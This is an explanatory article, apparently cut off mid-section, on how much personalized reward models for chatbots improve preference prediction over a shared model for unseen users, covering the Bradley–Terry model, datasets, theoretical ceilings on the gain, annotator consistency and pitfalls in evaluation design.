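# How much personalized reward models improve on one shared model for unseen users

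## What reward models predict and what personalizing them means

A reward model is a program that scores a chatbot's response to a prompt. It is trained on many choices people have made between two responses to the same prompt, and it learns to give the higher score to the response that people would probably pick. Developers use the scores to train the chatbot or to select among several draft answers. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice as pooling all the choices and fitting one notion of a good response for the whole population. A personalized reward model's scores also depend on the user. Developers will want to know how much this improves predictions for people whose choices were not used in training.

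Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply wishes the user the love and support of their faith. The other reminds them that healing takes time and doesn't mention religion. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses this invented example to illustrate a split between two groups of users with different values. We'll call a user who prefers the religious reply Ana and one who prefers the secular reply Ben.

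Developers train a shared reward model on people's pooled choices, and it gives each reply the same score for every reader. Ana chose the religious reply and Ben chose the secular one, so whichever reply scores higher, the model predicts one of their choices wrongly. Training on more of their choices would not help, because the model receives the prompt and the reply but no information about the reader.

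For many pairs of responses, most people would prefer the same one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between real people and chatbots. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer, as would nearly anyone who wanted the current president's name. For a pair like this, a reward model needs only one score per response and no information about the user.

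### The Bradley–Terry model

People hesitate, misread and change their minds, so reward models usually predict a probability of choosing a response. The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for the two responses, and r(x, y) for the score of a response. Then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

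The function σ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of zero gives 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the difference grows. If the secular reply scores 2.0 and the religious reply 1.2, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted chance that a user picks the secular reply is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 69%.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Xu and colleagues give an example in which one prompt's responses score 101 and 100, and another's score 1 and 0. In both cases, the formula gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred. A score of 100 is therefore neither good nor bad by itself, and scores for different prompts are not comparable unless the developer adds a further constraint.

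To train the model, the developer starts with the responses people chose and adjusts the model's scores to make those choices as probable as possible. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used this procedure for summaries of Reddit posts. Each choice adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen response. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.37 for Ben's choice and 1.17 for Ana's, or 1.54 in total. Equal scores for the two replies would give a penalty of 0.69 for each choice, or 1.39 in total, which is the lowest possible total, so training on Ana and Ben alone would give both replies the same score.

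In a larger group where seven users in ten side with Ben, the best difference in reward is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and the formula gives a 70% chance that the secular reply is preferred. This describes the group exactly, but it predicts Ana's choice badly and understates how likely Ben is to choose the secular reply.

Personalizing the model means adding the user, u, to the score:

P(user u prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y, u) − r(x, y′, u)).

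The model can now score the secular reply 1.5 higher than the other reply for Ben and 1.5 lower for Ana. It then predicts an 82% chance that each of them chooses the reply they prefer, and the total log loss for the two choices falls from 1.39 to 0.40. In practice, u may be an identifier with its own fitted numbers, a handful of past choices, or a written description of the person.

A personalized reward model needs to capture how a user's taste changes the gap between the scores of two responses. Xu and colleagues point out that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt and the user leaves the predicted choice unchanged, because the amount appears in both scores and cancels. A model that learned only that a user rates everything generously would therefore predict that user's choices no better than before.

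*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each user has a hidden reward function and always chooses the response it ranks higher. A user who sees the same pair twice therefore gives the same answer both times, whereas the Bradley–Terry model allows the answer to change.

### Pairwise accuracy

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out response pairs (pairs not used in training) where the model scores the user's preferred response higher. Guessing gives 50%. On the one pair where Ana and Ben disagree, a shared model gets 50%, and a personalized model that predicts both their preferences correctly gets 100%.

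The measure does not account for confidence. A prediction that a user has a 51% chance of picking the preferred response counts the same as a prediction of 99%, and a small change in a score matters only if it reverses the order of two responses.

Accuracy across users can be calculated by pooling all their preference pairs or by averaging each user's accuracy. If a model predicts 90 of one user's 100 preferences correctly and 5 of another's 10, pooling gives 95 out of 110, or 86%, while averaging gives 70%. Pooling gives more weight to users who supplied more data. Both conventions are in use, sometimes in the same comparison. On one of their datasets, Xu and colleagues average over users for most methods but pool the pairs for two others, whose released evaluation code pools them.

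The gain from personalization is the personalized model's pairwise accuracy minus a shared model's, in percentage points. Both models have to be trained on the same data; otherwise the difference also includes the effect of the extra data. This is a particular risk when the comparison is with a base model, which is a ready-made reward model not trained on the dataset being used.

### Seen and unseen users

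A test can ask for three quite different things under the name of personalization, depending on what the model already has from the person.

The easiest case is a seen user. The training data includes some of Ana's choices, and the test uses new pairs from her. During training, the model could fit parameters specific to Ana along with those that all users share.

An unseen user is someone whose choices were not used to train the shared parts of the model. If an unseen user has since made a few choices, the developer can use them for adaptation, which means fitting only the user-specific part of the model and leaving the rest fixed. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) explicitly distinguishes this case from new prompts by seen users. The pairs used for adaptation must be different from those used for testing. For its experiments on Reddit summaries, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) divides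 people into equal groups of seen and unseen users, trains on 100 or 150 pairs from each seen user, and allows 50 pairs from each unseen user for adaptation.

The third possibility is an unseen user with no past choices, so u is empty. Researchers call this the zero-shot case. A model that relies on past choices has to treat all such users alike, so none of its accuracy comes from information about the individual. Personalizing requires other information. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that standard personalized models depend on persistent user identifiers or interaction logs, and it adapts them to the zero-shot case, with a text description of the user as an optional input.

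A deployed assistant mostly serves unseen users, because people sign up after training has finished. New users have made no comparisons on their first day and probably make few later, since each one requires reading two responses and choosing between them. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, participants spent 70 minutes on average filling in a survey and holding about six conversations. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical to gather enough data for a separate model, or even a small separate set of model weights, for every user, so they frame the task as using the histories of earlier users to serve a new one.

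A user counts as unseen if the developer has not trained the shared parts of the reward model on their choices, even if they have used the assistant for a year. Accuracy for seen users measures how well the method works for the people who supplied its training data. A developer deciding whether to offer personalization to new customers needs to know the accuracy for unseen users.

### Where the preferences come from

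Six datasets recur in this research. Four record the choices of real people, and the other two simulate users with a rule, a reward model or a role-playing language model.

| Dataset | Who or what supplies the preferences | Real people? | Users | Choices per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Recruited participants, rating replies in their own conversations | Yes | 1,500 surveyed; 1,396 held conversations | Median 19 |
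| Community Alignment | Paid annotators in five countries, picking the best of four replies | Yes | 3,603 | Median 67 |
| Reddit TL;DR summaries | Hired labelers, comparing two summaries of a post | Yes | 40 in the version for personalization | About 3,750 pairs |
| Personalized Chatbot Arena subset | Users of a site for comparing chatbots | Yes | 131 | Median 7 pairs |
| PersonalLLM | Weighted mixtures of ten reward models | No | Any number; 1,000 in its makers' analyses | Any number |
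| P-SOUPS | A language model with instructions to favour certain qualities | No | Preference profiles, not individuals | Set by the experimenter |

PRISM participants talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose, though they were sometimes prompted to discuss their values or controversial topics. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. Later turns offered two responses from the model whose answer the participant had rated highest. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what a good response was because they wanted the participants' own judgments. The participants were born in 75 countries, but the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people and includes only English speakers.

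Community Alignment has more choices per person, and two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English. Zhang and colleagues, who collected it, worried that ordinary chatbot responses are too similar. If no model ever offers Ana the religious reply, her choices can't show that she wants it. They therefore had one model write several deliberately different responses at once. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so their disagreements can be seen directly. PRISM has only one person per prompt, so a model has to infer how people differ by using their choices on different questions.

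The Reddit labelers are also real people, but Stiennon and colleagues trained them to agree with the researchers' idea of a good summary, kept those who passed a threshold for agreement, and dismissed the lowest performers. This is sensible for building a shared model, but it removes some of the individual taste that a personalized model is meant to capture. The version in the table, from *One Adapts to Any*, keeps only labelers with at least 50 annotations. Its counts are hard to reconcile with the original dataset. It lists 40 people with 3,750 pairs each, which would make 150,000 pairs, but Stiennon and colleagues report releasing 64,832 comparisons. The discrepancy matters less for the experiments than it might seem, because they use at most 100 or 150 training pairs per seen user.

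Ryan and colleagues made the Chatbot Arena subset from 33,000 conversations by 13,383 users, who had judged two anonymous chatbots side by side. They kept users with at least five pairs, had a language model rate queries for their potential for personalization, and kept only the pairs on which five automated judges disagreed strongly. This subset concentrates on contentious cases, so accuracy on it is weak evidence of accuracy on everyday traffic. Xu and colleagues also test on Chatbot Arena, but they use 25 labeled pairs per seen user and 12 per unseen user, so their subset is different.

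Studies use different subsets of PRISM's participants. *One Adapts to Any* drops those with fewer than six dialogues, leaving 1,287, while Ryan and colleagues filter down to 723. Two results reported on PRISM may therefore come from substantially different groups of people.

The unit of counting also varies. Rating four responses implicitly ranks six pairs, while picking the best of four ranks three pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, get 57,900 pairs from 27,200 turns in PRISM, and 137,000 pairs from 45,800 turns by only about 770 users in the balanced English part of Community Alignment. Pairs from the same turn share responses and a reader, so they carry less information about a person than the same number of separate choices would.

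With simulated users, the experimenter decides how many there are and how they differ. PersonalLLM contains 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, and ten existing reward models have scored every response. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, and the user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the ten scores. Zollo and colleagues draw the weights at random from a distribution with one adjustable setting. At low values, each user's scores nearly match those of one reward model, and at high values the users become alike. Zollo and colleagues offer these users as a way to test methods and do not claim that they closely resemble people. P-SOUPS, short for Personalized Soups, bases preferences on response qualities fixed in advance, so methods are tested on a known set of preferences.

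A dataset can contain human ratings and still have simulated users. In HelpSteer2, another dataset in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, people rated responses on several attributes, but the "users" are artificial weightings of those attributes. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests on two more datasets of simulated preferences, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, which also define users by the dimensions of quality they favour. All three datasets define a user's taste as a combination of a few named qualities, and only data from real people can show whether Ana's taste has that form.

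## Calculating the largest gain that personalization could give

Before building a personalized model, a developer can estimate the most it could add. This limit depends on how many users lean away from the majority's preferred response and how reliably those users choose the response they lean towards. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a game.

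A player sees a prompt with two responses and picks one. A randomly chosen user then picks the response they prefer, and the player wins the round if the two picks match. Write z(h) for the probability that user h prefers the first response, and E z for the average of z over all users. Always picking the first response wins a share E z of the rounds, and always picking the second wins 1 − E z. A player who has to commit before knowing who the user is can therefore do no better than

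shared choice: max(E z, 1 − E z).

Varying a shared model's answer from round to round doesn't make it match people's preferences more often. Barreto and colleagues imagine a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the first answer fails the same 49% every time. Giving each answer in proportion to its popularity fails everyone about half the time, and it matches people's preferences in 50.02% of rounds instead of 51%.

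Now let the player see the user before picking. The best strategy is to choose whichever response that user is more likely to prefer, which wins

personalized choice: E max(z, 1 − z).

The largest possible gain is the second quantity minus the first. Winning a round means ranking a pair correctly, so both quantities are pairwise accuracies and the difference between them is in percentage points. The difference can't be negative, because a player who knows the user can still make the shared choice.

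If the first response is the majority's choice, the largest possible gain is the average over users of max(0, 1 − 2z), where z is the probability that a user picks that response. A user who picks it at least half the time contributes nothing, while one who picks it only one time in ten contributes 0.8.

### Two populations with the same split

In the example of the grieving user, the secular reply is the first response. In a divided population, 70% of users resemble Ben and choose the secular reply with probability 0.9, while 30% resemble Ana and choose it with probability 0.1. The average probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. In a uniform population, every user chooses the secular reply with probability 0.66. Perhaps they all find the two replies about equally good, and their mood or the order on the screen determines which one they choose.

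| | Divided population | Uniform population |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices for the secular reply | 66% | 66% |
| Best shared accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Best personalized accuracy | 90% | 66% |
| Ceiling on the gain | 24 points | 0 points |
| Chance that two different people agree | 55% | 55% |
| Chance that one person repeats their own choice | 82% | 55% |

The 24-point gain is an average, and no single user gains that amount. Personalization raises accuracy from 10% to 90% for users like Ana and leaves it at 90% for users like Ben.

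With one choice per person, a developer would see a 66/34 split in both populations. Recruiting more people would only measure the 66% more precisely. Two strangers would also agree equally often in both populations, 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²). The populations differ only when the same person makes the same comparison again. A user in the divided population repeats their choice with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, while a user in the uniform population does so with probability 55%, the same as for two strangers. A developer therefore can't calculate the largest possible gain from disagreement in pooled data without repeated choices by the same person.

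Choices on different pairs give indirect evidence about the ceiling. If Ana prefers religious replies to questions about illness and marriage, she will probably prefer one here too. Personalized models rely on such patterns, and if one beats the best possible shared choice, the ceiling must be above zero. The ceiling could still be above zero if the model shows no gain, because the model may have missed real differences between users.

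The ceiling also assumes that the player knows each user's leaning exactly. Suppose instead that a few past choices let a developer sort users in the divided population into the right group 80% of the time. Accuracy then rises from 66% to 74%, a gain of only 8 of the possible 24 points. Misclassifying users like Ben, whom the shared model already served well, cancels much of the gain on users like Ana.

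### From one pair to a whole dataset

Most datasets mix contested pairs with pairs on which nearly everyone prefers the same response, such as the two answers about the South African president. The ceiling for a dataset is the average of the ceilings for its pairs. If users split on 27% of the pairs as they do in the divided population, and personalization gains nothing on the rest, the ceiling falls from 24 points to 0.27 × 24, or about 6.5 points. If users also choose the better response 90% of the time on the uncontested pairs, the best shared model would score 83.5% and the best personalized one 90%.

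A researcher can therefore raise the largest possible gain by choosing test pairs on which users disagree. In one set of experiments, Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten existing reward models as simulated users. These models often agreed with one another, so the researchers discarded every pair on which two or fewer of them opposed the majority. On the remaining pairs, a single shared choice can satisfy at most five users in eight, or seven in ten. Because the simulated users never contradict themselves, a personalized model could satisfy all of them, so the largest possible gain is at least 37.5 percentage points with eight users and at least 30 with ten. Such a test can show whether a method can use disagreement when there is plenty of it, but the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much the method would help on ordinary traffic.

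The 27% in the example comes from real people. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured disagreement in three datasets before comparing personalization methods on them. They counted the pairs on which any user differed from the others, and the pairs on which at least 30% of users differed from the majority. They also calculated how often each user's choice matched the majority vote.

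| Dataset | Users | Any disagreement | Strong disagreement | Majority vote matches a user's choice | Consistency of each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | Unknown |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | Perfect by construction |
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated profiles | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | Perfect by construction |

A single disagreement rate is not enough to estimate the potential gain, as the two simulated datasets show. PersonalLLM has more pairs with some disagreement than TL;DR does, but fewer with strong disagreement. Much of its potential gain would go to one simulated user, who agrees with the majority only a third of the time, so a majority vote predicts that user's choices less accurately than random guessing. In P-SOUPS, which was built with opposing preferences in every dimension, a majority vote is barely better than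 random guessing for every user.

The TL;DR figures come from the five labelers who supplied the most annotations, which allows a more precise calculation. With five people, a dissenting share of at least 30% means a three-to-two split. If all five judged every pair, 51% of the pairs were unanimous, 22% split four to one and 27% split three to two. The average labeler then matches the majority on 0.51 + 0.22 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.6 = 85% of pairs, which fits the range in the table. No shared model could score above 85% on these choices. If each labeler would always repeat their own choices, personalization could add at most the remaining 15 points.

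The labelers may not be so consistent. Five people tossing coins split three to two 62.5% of the time, so the same 27% rate of three-to-two splits would appear if the labelers had no preference on about 43% of the pairs and picked at random. Occasional slips on the clearer pairs could explain the rest of the disagreement, in which case the ceiling would be close to zero. A low ceiling is more plausible because the labelers were trained to agree with researchers. By the same arithmetic, two of the five labelers agree on about 75% of pairs. Stiennon and colleagues, who collected the data, found similar rates, with labelers agreeing with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreeing with each other 73% of the time.

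The 85% agreement with the majority vote also overstates how often a shared model's choices would match an unseen user's. Each labeler's own vote helps decide the majority, so even the five coin-tossers would match their own majority 69% of the time. An unseen user has no vote in the training data.

### Room for personalization and the error of the shared model

Dong and colleagues define the "room for personalization", their term for the largest possible improvement, as the gap between the accuracy of a non-personalized reward model and the consistency of individual users. User consistency plays the same role as the personalized score in the choice game. Barreto and colleagues measure the gain from the best possible shared choice, whereas Dong and colleagues measure it from a trained model, which makes ordinary mistakes.

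On TL;DR, Dong and colleagues' shared model scored at most 64% on the same five labelers, whom the majority vote matches about 85% of the time. Suppose that no model could predict these people more than 90% of the time. A personalized model could then gain up to 26 points over the shared model, but 21 of those points are the gap between the shared model and the majority vote. Only about 5 would require knowing who the user is. Part of the 21 points may be out of reach, because the majority vote's match rate is inflated and a vote is hard to predict from the text alone. Even so, most of the observed error concerns preferences that the labelers share.

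Ordinary improvements can remove some of that error. When Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes on these summaries, doubling the training data added about 1.1 points of accuracy and doubling the model's size added about 1.8. At that rate, a model four times as large would gain about 3.6 points without any information about users. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, the best personalized model was 4 points more accurate than the shared one on labelers it had trained on, but its 68% accuracy was still well below that of the majority vote.

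Accuracies from other studies of TL;DR aren't directly comparable to the 85%. The version with 40 labelers includes people who may disagree more or less than these five, so its majority-vote figure has to be calculated separately, which isn't possible if the labelers judged different posts.

Dong and colleagues found that personalization helped most on the datasets where they had measured the most disagreement, as the choice game predicts. For users in the training data, the best personalized model gained 37 points on P-SOUPS and 14 on PersonalLLM, which both use simulated users, compared with 4 points on TL;DR, which uses real people. Three datasets are too few to establish how closely gains track the room for improvement, and the two with large gains also have perfectly consistent users.

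A measured gain can exceed the ceiling from the choice game if the personalized model also predicts what everyone likes better than the shared model does, which could result from extra parameters or a better training procedure. A large gain over a weak shared model is therefore poor evidence that users differ.

### How consistently people choose

Dong and colleagues had no repeated annotations for TL;DR, so they entered a question mark for consistency. They suggest that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9, by analogy with survey research, where a Cronbach's alpha of 0.7 to 0.9 is desirable. Alpha measures how closely respondents' answers to related questions correlate, not the probability that a person will pick the same response twice, so the 0.9 limit is an assumption when applied to reward modeling.

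A few researchers have asked people to judge the same AI responses twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

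If people repeat 68% of their choices, the best possible accuracy for a model is between 68% and 80%. Accuracy can exceed the repeat rate because both of the person's choices are noisy and the model has to predict only one of them. Suppose a person picks the response they lean towards with the same probability q on every pair. Two independent choices then match with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this to 0.68 gives q = 0.80, so a model that always predicted the response the person leans towards would be right 80% of the time. If people instead had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the others, they would still repeat 68% of their choices, but the best possible accuracy would be only 68%.

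The same correction matters when judging a trained model. The reward model in this study predicted 72.8% of strong preferences for participants absent from its training data, close to the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their own strong preferences. The model may still have room to improve, because that repeat rate is compatible with a best accuracy of up to 85%.

These estimates are rough. With 75 comparisons, the repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the uncertainty is greater because the comparisons came from only ten people. Participants could also answer that the two responses were about the same, and switching to that answer the second time counted as inconsistent, so a forced choice might have produced a higher rate. Remembering the first session would also raise the rate, since the two choices would no longer be independent.

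The maximum gain falls quickly as users become less consistent. If a share d of users, less than half, prefers the minority's response and every user chooses the response they prefer with probability q, the maximum gain on that pair is d × (2q − 1). When d is 0.3, this is 24 percentage points if q is 0.9 and 18 if q is 0.8. On the pessimistic reading of the 68%, where q is 0.68 and most choices are random, it is about 11. If 27% of pairs split users this way, the maximum gains for the whole dataset are about 6.5, 4.9 and 2.9 points.

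In *AttuneBench* (2026), an emotional intelligence benchmark for language models, annotators predicted the choices that participants had made in conversations with language models. One annotator had also been a participant. Asked weeks later about their own conversation, they matched 60% of their earlier pairwise choices, compared with an average of 63.6% for six other people's conversations. One person is too few to generalize from, but the result would be unsurprising if many of the pairs were close calls.

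*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 683 cases in PRISM in which a participant rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

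Ratings can change without changing which response a participant prefers, as when someone feels generous one day and scores both responses 20 points higher. The 20% is therefore not the rate at which preferences reversed, and nobody can calculate a ceiling for PRISM from it. It does make it implausible that these participants were perfectly consistent, especially where they had little reason to care. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 large discrepancies on identical exchanges and judged that 25 involved content, such as greetings, on which there was no real preference to measure.

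They also point out that repeated choices can't show whether annotators differ in what they want or in how they read the instructions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will choose consistently, so the data will show a stable difference between them. A personalized model could learn that difference and predict their choices more accurately, even if both people would want the same response from an assistant in daily use. Better instructions would remove the disagreement and reduce the largest gain that personalization could give.

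### What it costs to learn the differences

The ceiling describes a player who already knows what each user likes. A developer has to learn this from a limited number of raters, and Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the resulting error. Suppose m raters each make n choices. For a given model, let L_S be its average loss on those choices and L_D its average loss over the whole population, including people who rated nothing. The loss is the logarithmic penalty for a poor prediction, capped and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

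|L_D − L_S| ≤ (1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

The square root contains two sources of variation. W is how much the loss varies across one person's choices, averaged over people. B is how much the average loss varies between people, and it is large if the model predicts Ben well and Ana badly. Collecting more choices per rater divides W by a larger n but does not change B. Only adding raters, which increases m, can reduce the effect of B.

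The numbers below use W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, picked for illustration.

| Raters | Choices per rater | Total choices | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |

Collecting a hundred times as many choices from the same 100 people barely changes the bound, but spreading the original 1,000 choices over 1,000 people more than halves it. Intuitively, a developer who has studied 100 people exhaustively still knows nothing directly about the next customer. For a fixed total number of choices, the bound is smallest when each rater makes only one.

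Collecting only one choice from each rater would be an awkward way to train a personalized model, because one choice reveals very little about a person's taste. The bound limits only the gap between the training loss and the true loss for a given model, so it doesn't guarantee that the developer can find a good model from such data. Barreto and colleagues accept that getting a few choices from each of many raters may not always be feasible, and present the result as a guide to the trade-off. Their own method represents each user by a set of weights on shared features, and still needs further choices from every new user to set those weights.

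A second bound compares the model that training selects with the best of the candidates it could have selected. The formula is similar, except that g now includes the logarithm of the number of candidates, counting models with nearly identical losses as one. Letting predictions depend on the user adds personalized models to the shared ones, but even a thousandfold increase in the number of candidates adds only 6.9 to g.

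Whether the benefit of personalization outweighs the penalty depends on how much users disagree. If all users have the same preferences, one of the shared models is already the best in the larger set, so the user-specific parameters bring no benefit. They generally raise the bound, and the developer may need more data to match the accuracy of a shared model. If users disagree, the best personalized model has a lower true loss than any shared one. It may also treat Ana and Ben more evenly, which reduces B and offsets part of the penalty when each rater has supplied many choices.

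Both results are upper limits on error, so a higher limit doesn't prove that a particular personalized model will do worse. But they do explain how one could score below the shared model on new users. When personalization can add at most 3 to 6 points, a modest error in estimating each person's taste can cancel the whole gain.

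## How to test the gain on new users

A test has to be accurate to about a point to detect a gain of a few points. Several common shortcuts cause larger errors, and many of them favour the personalized model.

### The procedure

Suppose a developer has the choices of 1,000 people and wants to know how much personalization would help the next customer. The steps, in order, are:

1. Split the people. The developer sets aside 200 as unseen users and trains the shared parts of every model on the other 800.
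2. Split each unseen user's choices by conversation, so that some conversations supply the adaptation choices and others supply the test pairs. The test prompts should also be absent from the 800 people's training data.
3. Fix the number of adaptation choices per user, and give every personalized method the same ones.
4. Choose the training settings on validation data, which is separate from the training and test data.
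5. Score the held-out pairs with every model, and record which models got each pair right.
6. Report accuracy both pooled over pairs and averaged over users, along with the number of test pairs per user.

A gain from 50 adaptation choices is poor evidence of a gain from five. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) adapted a model to 60 unseen users with 5, 10, 25 and 50 choices each, which shows how the gain changes as people make more choices. Using 50 choices also narrows the test group, because only people who made more than 50 have any left for testing. Those people may not resemble a customer who makes six.

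The shared model needs to be tuned as carefully as the personalized one. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained shared reward models, held-out accuracy was highest after one pass through the data, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment. After three passes, which they used to study memorization, it was 63% and 69%. A developer who stopped training the personalized model at its best point but gave the shared model three passes could therefore see a gain of 2 or 3 points even if the personalized model had learned nothing about individuals.

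Settings can also look best by luck. Eldagla and colleagues found that changing only a model's random starting values moved validation accuracy by about 3 points either way, while the settings they were comparing differed by about 0.1. They gave every configuration the same starting values to avoid picking the luckiest run. For a test on new users, some of the validation data should come from people outside the training set, because settings that suit a seen user with 200 choices may let the model overfit a new user's five.

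Averages over users are useful, but results for single users are very noisy. With 15 test pairs and an accuracy around 65%, the standard error of one user's accuracy is about 12 points. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, show how this noise can mislead. They studied a language model that sorts news articles into categories with the help of a user's past articles, with about five test articles per user. With the larger of their two models, a tenth of the users seemed to account for half of the effect of supplying the right person's history. They then redrew each user's outcomes from the outcomes of the whole group, so that everyone had the same expected effect, and found almost the same concentration. A claim that personalization greatly helps a minority of users needs the same check.

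### What each baseline measures

The table gives invented results for one experiment on new users. The personalized model scores 68%.

| Model compared with the personalized one | Accuracy | Personalized model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62% | 6 points |
| Shared model trained on the same data | 67% | 1 point |
| Personalized model with its user-specific part set to zero | 66% | 2 points |
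| Personalized model fitted to another user | 64% | 4 points |

The gain from personalization is the personalized model's lead over the shared model, which is 1 point. Its lead over the base model, which had no training on this dataset, is 6 points, but 5 of those come from ordinary training on pooled choices, which raised accuracy from 62% to 67%. A developer who reported only the 6-point lead would credit personalization with all of it. The base model is still worth including because it shows whether training on the dataset was worthwhile.

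A developer can measure how much a fitted model relies on its user-specific part by setting that part to zero. Eldagla and colleagues designed their method to allow this. They write each user's weights as w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ is common to everyone and δ_u is the user's departure from it, so removing δ_u leaves a shared model without retraining. In the method of Bose and colleagues, the weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so a developer can't set them all to zero but can reasonably substitute the average of the seen users' weights.

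This comparison can overstate the gain, because a model trained with user information may come to depend on it. In the news experiment by Romanova and colleagues, hiding the user's history during testing lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, from 79.4% to 74.5%. But a model trained without any history scored 77.1%, so the history added only 2.3 points. A separately trained shared model is therefore the better baseline for measuring the gain, while hiding the user information during testing helps to locate where the gain comes from.

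Predicting one user's choices with a model fitted to another user tests whether it matters whose choices the model adapted to. If Ben's fitted model predicts Ana's choices as well as her own does, any improvement over the shared model must come from something other than adapting to Ana, such as extra parameters. Eldagla and colleagues define the gain from personalization as the difference in performance between a user's own fitted model and a randomly chosen user's. This is a stricter test of whether the model has learned individual tastes than comparing it with the shared model, but it is a poor estimate of the benefit to a customer, because a model fitted to someone else can predict worse than the shared model.

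How much a stranger's history lowers accuracy varies between tasks. *APeB* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, includes a test on 500 sessions in which a model chooses between options with or without a user's history. GPT-4.1 had a pairwise accuracy of 68.3% with no history, 67.7% with a stranger's and 79.3% with the user's own, so the gain from the user's own history was 11.0 points over no history and 11.6 over a stranger's. In the news experiment, a stranger's history cut accuracy to 69.2%. The user's own history was 10.1 points better than that, more than four times its gain over no history.

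A stranger may also have asked about different topics than the user did. When Romanova and colleagues repeated the comparison for users absent from training, the user's own history beat a random person's by 7.9 points, but it beat that of a person with similar reading by only 0.65 points (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2). Most of the apparent personal effect came from topic. Neither study tested reward models, but the same problem would arise if Ana had compared replies about grief and the stranger had compared replies about programming. The comparison is fairer if the stranger judged similar prompts.

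### Planting preferences to check a null result

If the measured gain is zero, the users may all want the same things, or they may differ in ways the method can't learn from so few choices. A planted-preference test helps distinguish these explanations. The developer adds known individual preferences to the data, runs the same procedure and checks whether the method finds them.

Eldagla and colleagues tested their method by adding known preferences to real response pairs from PRISM. A reward model represents each response as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and a quality such as confident writing corresponds roughly to a direction in embedding space. They took the difference between the two embeddings in each pair, removed any existing preference along one direction, and added a preference of known strength. One group of users favoured the quality and the other disliked it, so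 no shared model could satisfy both. Each user had 15 pairs, to match the small amount of data PRISM has per person. They also ran the test with a strength of zero, where a sound method should find nothing. Their method recovered the preferences at the non-zero strengths they tried, so a shortage of data alone would not have hidden individual preferences of that kind.

The researchers also built a dataset of 60 simulated users whose true rewards they knew exactly. All the users judged the same pool of responses. If each user had judged responses written to suit them, a shared model could have scored well by recognizing the tailored response in each pair. Because the researchers knew the true rewards, they also knew the best possible score and could attribute any shortfall to the method.

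Real users may still differ even if the method passes the planted test. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences could be weaker than the planted ones or take a form that their model can't represent. Simulated users are also more consistent than people. A harder test would reverse a fifth of the planted choices at random, to imitate people who pick the response they lean towards 80% of the time, and then weaken the planted preferences until the method fails. A null result on the real data would then be evidence only against preferences stronger than that threshold.

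### How information leaks into the test

Leakage occurs when information about the test choices reaches a model during training or adaptation. It happens especially easily when several pairs come from the same prompt. Say Ana rates four replies, A to D, and likes A best. The developer adapts a model on her choices of A over B and A over C, then tests it on A against D. The model can get the test pair right just by giving A a high score, without learning anything that applies to her next question. The shared model isn't given Ana's ratings, so the leak looks like a gain from personalization.

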